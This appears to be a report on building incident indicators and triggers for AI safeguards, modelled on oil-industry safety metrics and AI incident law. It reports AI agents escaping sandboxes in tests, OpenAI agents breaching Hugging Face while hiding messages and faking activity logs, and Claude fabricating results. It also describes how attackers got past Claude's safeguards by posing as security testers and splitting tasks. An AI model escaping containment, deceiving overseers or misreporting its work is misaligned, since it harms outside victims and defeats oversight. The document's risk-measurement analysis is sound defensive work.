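Developers publish many type B figures, and these depend heavily on the test. Several concern sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites the Opus 5.5 system card's finding that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 tries to escape in ordinary work.

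Another test gave a much higher number. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including Opus 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. In only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. In a separate escape test, Opus 5.5 used outside material 3.3% of the time.

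The same model could thus pass or fail a developer's 5% tolerance for sandbox escapes, depending on the test, the instructions and what counts as an escape. When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and listed six rules about its boundary, they became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Because a company could otherwise meet its tolerance by rewriting a prompt, a trigger based on an escape rate has to specify the scenarios, the instructions, the active safeguards and the behaviour that counts as a failure.

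Type C figures are scarcer. Anthropic published one for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, based on monitoring its use inside the company. The model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is less than a hundredth of the 1.5% in the Opus 5.5 escape test, but the models, behaviours and units differ, and few ordinary tasks require an escape. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 attempts per million completions.

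Mills also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. The total included both internal tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts to bypass safeguards. It shows that the problem is widespread, but it could not serve as a type B or type C indicator because it would grow whenever the companies ran more tests.

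### Key risk and key control indicators

HSE leaves the size of a tolerance to managers' judgement. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive it. The paper starts from a "risk tolerance", the most risk that society will accept, which is broader than HSE's allowance for slippage in one indicator. A developer then chooses a key risk indicator (KRI) and a key control indicator (KCI), the pair of measurements that Stelling and colleagues later looked for in companies' frameworks. The risk tolerance and the KRI threshold together determine the minimum KCI threshold. In an example the paper labels fictional, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking challenges needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in damage below 1%.

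The formula *N* × *f* × *u* from earlier can show how this would work for the invented classifier. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to get help, that access to the model raises each one's chance of success by five percentage points, and that the risk tolerance is one additional attack per century, or 0.01 a year. The classifier may then fail to stop at most

*f* = 0.01 / (20 × 0.05) = 1%

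of these people. This matches the developer's 1% tolerance, but the developer measured the share of *attacks* that get through, and a person can attack more than once. Someone who makes ten independent attempts against a 1% failure rate has almost a 10% chance of success. To stop 99% of such people, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per attack, and to confirm that rate with 95% confidence it would need about 3,000 test attacks without a single success. Nobody knows the number of attackers or the uplift precisely either, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to link capabilities to risk in numbers.

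Their pairs differ from HSE's because HSE's two indicators both describe the same control, whereas a KRI describes the danger and a KCI describes the control. Either can be measured before harm or in use:

| | Before harm | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Key risk indicator | Score on a test of dangerous ability | Incidents caused with the help of AI models |
| Key control indicator | Share of test attacks that get through (type B) | Harmful answers found in real traffic (type C) |

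Campos and colleagues suggest that a KCI could be either a score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken interactions per month, but dual assurance would require both.

They also suggest setting some KRI thresholds on events after release, in case the original risk estimate was too optimistic. Suppose incidents keep rising even though the classifier passes its tests and reviewers find few harmful answers. The developer may have underestimated the number of attackers or the uplift, or its reviewers may be missing failures. If its estimates were wrong, meeting the old 1% tolerance won't be enough, and the developer will need a stricter one.

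## Defining the events to be counted

A developer has to define an incident before it can count incidents for a trigger. BP's refineries in Toledo and Carson measured overdue pipe inspections in different units, so nobody could compare their totals. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recommends that an indicator be "repeatable", meaning that different trained people who measure the same event get the same result. The oil industry achieves this mostly by defining events with numbers, whereas AI laws depend more on wording that lawyers can dispute.

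### How the oil industry counts a leak

API RP 754, the standard that followed Texas City, has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the releases with the worst consequences, and Tier 2 covers less serious ones. Tier 3 covers near misses and other challenges to safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how well a site carries out its routine safety work. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use the other two internally.

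In the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a reportable event begins with an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from a process, even steam. The release belongs to Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it has at least one consequence from a list. The main ones are:

| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a worker | Death, or an injury that keeps the worker off work | Any recordable injury |
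| Harm to an outsider | Death or hospital admission | – |
| Disruption nearby | Official order to evacuate or shelter | – |
| Fire or explosion damage | At least $100,000 | At least $2,500 |
| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | At least 500 kg | At least 50 kg |
| Most toxic class of gas released outdoors within an hour | At least 5 kg | At least 0.5 kg |

Much of the guide defines terms that could otherwise be disputed after an incident. The cost of fire damage includes repairs and clean-up but not lost production or fines. A night in the emergency room does not count as a hospital admission. Lower limits apply to indoor releases, which are those that happen within four walls, a floor and a roof, even with the doors open. Each site also decides before any incident which company is responsible for it.

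Tier 1 events vary widely, so companies also give each one a severity score. An event can earn 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories: harm to people, fire damage, amount released, disruption nearby and environmental damage. An explosion that kills one worker (9 points) and does $2 million of damage (3 points) scores 12. The top level for harm to people is "multiple fatalities", so two deaths earn the same 27 points as the fifteen at Texas City. The American Petroleum Institute warns against treating a higher score as proof that one event was worse than another.

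To compare sites of different sizes, companies calculate a rate:

rate = (number of events / total working hours) × 200,000.

About 100 full-time employees work 200,000 hours in a year, so a refinery with 1,000 workers and two Tier 1 events in a year would have a rate of 0.2 per 200,000 hours. The American Petroleum Institute chose working hours as a compromise between easily available data, relevance to harm and suitability for different kinds of plant. But if the refinery automates and halves its workforce, its rate doubles to 0.4 even though it leaks as often as before. Companies also exclude the hours that builders spend on major construction projects, because including them would make a plant look safer while the work lasted.

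### What precise definitions leave out

The US Chemical Safety Board had asked for such a standard after Texas City, but was only partly satisfied with the first edition. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, noted that the definitions left out releases in which the controls "functioned as designed", emissions that regulations allow, and leak fires that workers control with jets of steam. Under the 2022 guide, gas that escapes through a safety valve still counts only if it has further effects, such as falling as liquid, reaching a place where it could hurt someone, or forcing a road to close. If the wind disperses it, the plant may have used its last defence without having a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event.

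Gomez also objected that the quantity limits apply only to what escapes within an hour. An outdoor leak of 40 kg of flammable gas an hour stays below both limits. After ten days it has released 9,600 kg, about 19 times the Tier 1 quantity, but the company does not have to report it unless the leak has some other listed consequence. A limit on the number of harmful answers per conversation would have the same flaw, because a patient user could spread a request over many conversations.

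Tiers 3 and 4 have no standard definitions, so Gomez considered them useful only within a site. This gap is serious because most sites have too few Tier 1 and 2 events to show a trend. He also criticised the committee that wrote the standard, on which managers formed a large majority. The steelworkers' union had left in protest at the imbalance.

Definitions also change. In 2021 the industry moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate acids in either tier, because spills of corrosive chemicals had tended to do less damage than leaks of toxic or flammable ones. CCPS acknowledges that this may lower the number of reported events without reducing the amount companies spill. An AI developer that revises its definitions should therefore recount earlier events under the new ones before comparing counts from different years.

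### Legal and database definitions of AI incidents

The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" once but sets separate duties for two kinds of product. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within set deadlines. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance narrows the part about rights to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, as a biased recruitment system might.

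Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury that results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is 10,000 times the fire damage that puts a refinery's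 leak in Tier 1.

The remaining category requires no injury or damage. It covers cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except during evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York amended its law in March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that the reporting deadline is much shorter than California's and that a developer must report as soon as it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027.

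Two other definitions serve research and policy rather than enforcement. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts cases in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment.

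| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does internal use count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, of a listed kind | Disputed | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, of a listed kind | Not before the system is on the market or in service | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |
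| California SB 53 | In three of four categories | Yes, except tests designed to elicit deception | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| OECD | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | Yes | None |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes, if it becomes public | None |

A trigger that counted only SB 53 incidents would probably have recorded none in 2026. Fischer and Presta found that no case of AI agents breaking out of their test environments had clearly met the state laws' definition. A count from the AI Incident Database would be too broad, because it mixes serious harm with allegations and near misses.

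### The Hugging Face breach under these definitions

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of incident definitions because it did limited damage to an outside company during an internal evaluation. The AI Incident Database's definition plainly covers it. The OECD's probably does too, if the cost to Hugging Face counts as harm to property.

Jonathan Snow, a California state official, told legislators on 10 August that the breach had not met SB 53's threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His agency later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing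 OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the breach met any part of that category's definition. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every means available without trying to hide it. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy because the breach was so far from causing mass casualties.

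In late August, after Snow testified, METR's investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. This strengthens the case for deception but does little to show whether catastrophic risk had increased. The state's conclusion may well be correct, but two careful officials could disagree about it, and neither could have known about the faked logs by the 15-day deadline. They could much more easily agree that the agents had entered another company's computers without permission.

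OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The report does not prove that OpenAI had a duty to make it. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report a doubtful case without conceding much.

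Lawyers disagree about whether the breach caused a harm on the Act's list. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not, since it killed or injured nobody, left critical infrastructure running, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but are not binding.

They also disagree about whether the Act applies to internal tests. Article 2(8) exempts the testing of a model before it goes on the market, and Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* therefore concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The agents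 also ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If Sol was already on the European market, the exemption might cover only the unreleased model.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this breach but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the law better, since an outsider suffers the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. But it makes the reporting duty depend on a case-by-case judgement, which would come too late for a trigger.

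OpenAI's other decisions show how unpredictable the count would be. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although Hennis struggles to match that event to any harm on the list. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI reported only one of them because the events differed or because it read the law differently each time.

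The code of practice comes closer than the Act to what a trigger needs. The Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis finds them in three of the code's measures. One measure requires a company to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. This is a trigger based on lagging indicators, but it has no number that an auditor could check.

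### A four-tier scheme for AI

A developer could keep its legal reports separate and adapt the oil industry's tiers for its own trigger. A scheme for cyberattacks might look like this, with invented limits:

| Tier | What counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm to outsiders | A death or hospital admission; direct losses of at least $1 million; an essential service down for an hour |
| 2 | Lesser harm to outsiders | Direct losses of at least $10,000; any unauthorised access to an outsider's system |
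| 3 | Near misses | A user obtains a working exploit but attacks nobody; an agent leaves its sandbox but enters no one else's system |
| 4 | Results of routine checks | Share of planned test attacks completed; share that get through |

Tiers 1 to 3 contain lagging indicators and Tier 4 contains leading ones. CCPS does not draw a sharp line between Tiers 3 and 4, but a trigger needs one so that extra testing cannot inflate the number of near misses. A safeguard failure counts in Tier 4 if it happens during a planned test, and in one of Tiers 1 to 3 if it happens in real use. When the developer removes an account for misuse, it classifies the event by what the user had done before the removal.

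The Hugging Face breach would be at least a Tier 2 event because the agents entered an outsider's system, regardless of whether they had deceived anyone or whether the model was on the market. It would move up to Tier 1 if the direct losses reached $1 million, so the scheme has to define direct losses as carefully as the oil industry defines fire damage. They should include the victim's costs for investigating and repairing its systems, but not a fall in its share price.

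Events during **internal use** also have to be counted. The oil industry's standard excludes research laboratories but includes pilot plants, which make the equivalent of a saleable product before full production. A frontier model in its final tests is more like a pilot plant, since it can already do what the finished product will do and may have fewer safeguards. If the developer treated such a model as a laboratory experiment, the Hugging Face breach would not be counted.

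**What counts as one event** is less obvious for software than for a leak. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent counted separately, that one attack would outweigh years of other cases. It would make more sense to count each victim once in Tiers 1 and 2 and each successful method once in Tier 3, then use severity points to show size. A jailbreak that 300 people copied from a forum would then be one near miss with a high score, if none of them harmed anyone.

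**The responsible company** may also be unclear. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. This scheme would count three events, but Google and the laboratory might each leave the reporting to the other, or both might report, so that the industry's total counts each event twice. As in the oil industry, the parties should agree on who will report before the test begins. For a trigger that governs a model's safeguards, the developer is the natural choice, whoever was running the model.

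**The model's contribution** is the hardest thing to define. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". It also excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A trigger needs a similar exclusion for trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a thief's email. People will disagree more about the meaning of "materially" than about a dollar figure, so the scheme should include worked examples, as the oil industry's guides do.

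The developer can test its wording before any trigger depends on it by having two trained reviewers independently classify 20 past cases. Suppose each reviewer puts 16 cases in Tier 3 and four in Tier 2, and they agree on 18, or 90%. With those proportions, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is therefore about 0.69. The two disputed cases are the most useful result because they show which words to rewrite.

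### Whether to follow the count or the rate

AI has no obvious equivalent of working hours. Sessions are easy to count, but one may be a question about a recipe and another an agent that works on a company's servers for three days. If customers move from short chats to long agent tasks, the number of sessions may fall while the opportunities for harm grow. Hours of agent activity would be a better denominator for break-outs, and conversations about computer security would be a better one for requests for exploits. However, an update to the software that sorts conversations can change such narrow totals overnight. A developer could publish all sessions alongside one narrower measure for each danger, and exclude its own automated tests from both, as refineries exclude construction hours.

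Suppose a developer records 12 Tier 1 and 2 events in a year with 1 billion sessions. The next year it records 18 events in 2 billion sessions. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 12 to 9 events per billion sessions. (With numbers this small, part of the change could be chance.)

A trigger for stronger safeguards should follow the count rather than the rate, because its purpose is to limit the harm that people suffer. A billion more harmless conversations do not reduce the harm to the six additional victims. The risk tolerance in the earlier classifier example, one additional attack per century, was also an absolute number. The lower rate suggests that the average session has become safer, but not by enough to offset the growth in use. To keep the count at 12 while use doubled, the developer would have had to halve the rate to 6.

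A developer can also reduce the rate without making anyone safer. If it launches a free homework helper that adds another 2 billion sessions and no attacks, the same 18 events give a rate of 4.5 per billion.

The main objection to using a count is that it penalises a developer for gaining users. If a billion sessions and six attackers moved over from a rival, the developer's count would rise although the public was no worse off. An industry-wide count would show this, so regulators should check one before concluding that the total danger has grown. But this developer's safeguards now have to stop those attackers, and a larger company has more revenue to pay for better protection.

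The rate is still useful for comparing developers and for finding faults. If use fell from 2 billion sessions to 1 billion and the count stayed at 12, the rate would double, but a trigger based on the count would not fire. The safeguards might have weakened, or ordinary customers might have left while the attackers stayed. The developer should investigate a rise in the rate even when the count is steady, and reserve the mandatory response for a rise in the count.

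## What developers' misuse reports say about capability thresholds

A developer that adopts a scheme like this will find many of the scheme's events among the accounts it has closed for misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe some such account closures in public threat reports, which show what people have tried to do with AI models. Whether an alarming report proves that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on the threshold's criteria and how much the developer knows about the attacker.

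### From a closed account to a public report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six steps. Investigators detect a sign of misuse, review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the safeguards, and share it with governments, other companies and sometimes the public.

The first sign of misuse can be an automated alarm or a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes examples of both. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, and investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers. In another case, a group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

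Only a few takedowns become case studies. One analysis by Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, whereas the September report describes a few cyber operations in detail. The company chose them as the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warns that they are not typical. Choosing cases this way is sensible for alerting defenders, but it makes the number of published cases a poor measure of the amount of misuse. A better basis for an indicator is a search Anthropic ran on 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If the company repeated it every quarter with the same methods, it could look for a trend.

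Publication also takes time. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating its extent. It published the case in November. The next general threat report came ten months later and covered activity Anthropic had disrupted as far back as December. Anyone counting these reports would have recorded nothing for the first half of 2026, even though Anthropic was closing accounts throughout. A trigger should therefore use the developer's internal records and the date of detection.

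### What each company can see

Anthropic's September report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities).

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) deals mainly with scams and covert influence operations. Later editions have been narrower. One in June described two probably Chinese campaigns about American technology policy, and one in August described a Russian campaign to promote a self-described expert community. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) recounts that the October edition included a fake research organisation in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. These cases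 matter for elections and public debate, but OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for persuasion, so even a very successful propaganda campaign could not show that a model had crossed one.

Google can also see attacks from the victim's side through Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins, so its reports can cover attackers who use other companies' AI as well as misuse of its own Gemini models. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. In September the company described a campaign in which AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its headline from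 a remark by Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. If he is right, an investigator learns very little from the mere fact that an attacker used AI.

The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". It opens with attackers' move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. This is a change in how attackers work and does not show that a particular model has crossed a capability threshold.

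No company sees a whole attack. Anthropic can watch someone plan an influence operation but can't follow it once the content is online. An investigator at a victim's office sees the damage but not the attacker's conversations with the AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people combine AI with older tools and sometimes use different models for different parts of the work.

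### A ladder of evidence

It helps to grade each case by how much it establishes:

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone tried to use the model for harm | The user's requests |
| Help | The model did useful work towards the harm | The model's answers and what the user did with them |
| Success | The attack caused harm | The victim, or data the attacker stole |
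| Dependence | The attack would have failed without the model | A comparison with similar attackers who lacked it |

The evidence gets harder to find further down the table. A developer already has the requests and answers on its servers, but it usually needs a victim's cooperation to confirm that the misuse succeeded. To show that the success depended on the model, the developer has to estimate what would have happened without it.

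Threat reports often discuss dependence as "uplift", but Anthropic uses that word more broadly than is usual in capability thresholds. Anthropic means how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. If a gang could rob four companies a month without AI and robs 40 with it, the uplift in this sense is large, even though any one of the robberies might have succeeded without AI. A threshold about beginners instead depends on whether AI enables someone to rob a company when they could not have robbed even one before.

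### The extortion case

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped to find and enter vulnerable networks, sort the stolen data, decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking victims out of their systems, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

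This case reaches the grade of success because the criminal stole data, but it does not establish dependence. Criminals ran similar schemes before AI, and Anthropic argued only that the model made the work easier and faster for one person. The company later added that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs (which let staff connect to a network from outside) and that people stayed closely involved throughout. To show dependence, Anthropic would need to know what this person could do before using Claude, such as whether earlier attempts had failed.

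### The espionage case

Anthropic attributed the campaign it reported in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group got around Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a security company doing defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

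Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested attacks, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

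This percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In that example, the person did only about 3% to 4% of the work by time, if the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times with each other. But neither figure includes the software that the group built beforehand to coordinate Claude's tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building this software the hardest part of the operation. So an attack that is 90% autonomous while it runs can still require weeks of skilled human work beforehand.

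Claude also fabricated results, reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output. Investigators who read the logs also have to check the model's claims of success, because otherwise they would count break-ins that never happened.

Outside researchers disputed how much the report proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check for the attack. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately. The September 2026 report does publish such traces for several cases. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which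 ordinary tools could have done just as well. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17% and said this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the method. It also noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

Easterly's objection bears directly on whether the attack depended on Claude. The best evidence that it did is Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. A state can hire ten people, so the estimate suggests that the group saved labour rather than gained an ability it lacked. Beaumont's objection matters less for a threshold. Many organisations are still vulnerable to familiar attacks, so a model that can carry them out by itself is dangerous even if it invents no new ones.

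### A lone activist

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case that is more likely to have depended on the model. That spring, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, which the activist put into a site for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. Claude also helped develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and worked on at least four sites.

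One person would struggle to do all this by hand in a month or so. Anthropic writes that only a year earlier, a campaign against so many victims would have needed many skilled operators. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not compare the activist with similar people who lacked the model. The success rate was higher than in the espionage case (33% against 10% to 17%), but this does not prove that Claude had improved, because a think tank's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company's network.

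### Biology

The same report describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered worrying. In the one that began with the blocked grant application, the work planned at a military research institute would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The platform's developer later set it up to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude then helped edit some of the project's written results.

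In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic describes as its weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. A third user had Opus 5, a much more capable model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the project was about weakening a virus.

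In all three cases a model did useful work, but it is not clear that anyone attempted harm. The users were working scientists doing research that can lead to vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant to hurt anyone. The company concludes that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work, not that Claude is currently helping to bring a biological attack closer.

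| Case | Attempt | Help | Success | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, data theft | Not shown |
| Espionage, 2025 | Yes | Yes | A handful of about 30 targets | Disputed |
| Lone activist, 2026 | Yes | Yes | At least 14 of 42 targets | Plausible but untested |
| Google's zero-day, 2026 | Yes | Google believes so | Possibly prevented | Not shown |
| Bird flu research, 2026 | Intent unclear | Limited | No attack | Not shown |

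### Which grade a threshold needs

A threshold does not always require the highest grade of evidence. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do by itself, not whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. Detailed evidence that the model did the work could be enough if the targets were well protected and nobody guided the model. The espionage case falls short because people built the software, picked the targets and approved the attacks.

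OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks is closer to what happened in the espionage case. A model reaches that level if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Needing ten skilled hackers is such a bottleneck. The case is therefore fair evidence that a Claude model was near a threshold of this kind in September 2025, though it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published how often people had to step in.

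A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. To show this from a takedown, a developer would need to find a user who lacked the skills at the start and overcame a real obstacle because of the model. None of Anthropic's five biology cases comes close, since they involve trained researchers.

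A skilled group's success is weak evidence of what beginners could do with the same model, because the group already has many of the skills beginners lack. The spies in the 2025 campaign could build software to direct Claude, recognise its false claims and judge which step should come next. A beginner might have trusted the passwords that did not work and given up. But the model might also help beginners more than experts, because experts already know most of what it can teach them. A report about experts cannot show which of these possibilities is correct.

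Labels such as "student" or "lone actor" do not settle the matter. Anthropic's September report includes a Chinese hacking operation in which two of the operators were undergraduates. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The report also argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and adds that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how advanced it is. If so, they cannot infer the attacker's original skill from the result either. The early conversations may be more useful, because they can show what a user already understood and where they were stuck. (Calculating the uplift, and working out which of several models provided it, is a separate problem.)

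OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The Opus 5 grant application is slightly relevant to this threshold, because the model proposed a central hypothesis and designed experiments. But proposing research falls far short of producing a working pathogen, and the proposed research aimed to weaken a virus.

### Why silence proves so little

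Most capability thresholds depend on whether a model *can* do something. One well-documented case of a model doing it is enough to show that it has crossed the threshold, and stronger models from the same developer can probably do it too. A lack of cases is much weaker evidence that a model can't do it, because many things have to happen before there is public evidence of an ability.

Suppose a model really can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Imagine a 50% chance that some beginner tries within a year, a 20% chance that this person gets past the safeguards, a 50% chance that the developer notices and a 50% chance that it can establish what happened and publishes it. The chance of a report is then

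0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

Even if a model has crossed the threshold, there is a 97.5% chance that a year will pass without a report. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed it, and that a model that hasn't has a 0.1% chance of being reported by mistake. A year without a report would lower the auditor's estimate only to about 49%. A report would raise it to about 96%.

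A report is weaker evidence when it is more likely to be mistaken. If the chance of a mistaken report were 1% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would rise to only 71%. The disputes about the espionage case therefore matter, and a developer should let outsiders examine the logs before it relies on a single dramatic case. An absence of reports would be more informative for common crimes such as fraud, because many people attempt them and victims complain. A developer can also improve its estimate by measuring how much misuse it misses.

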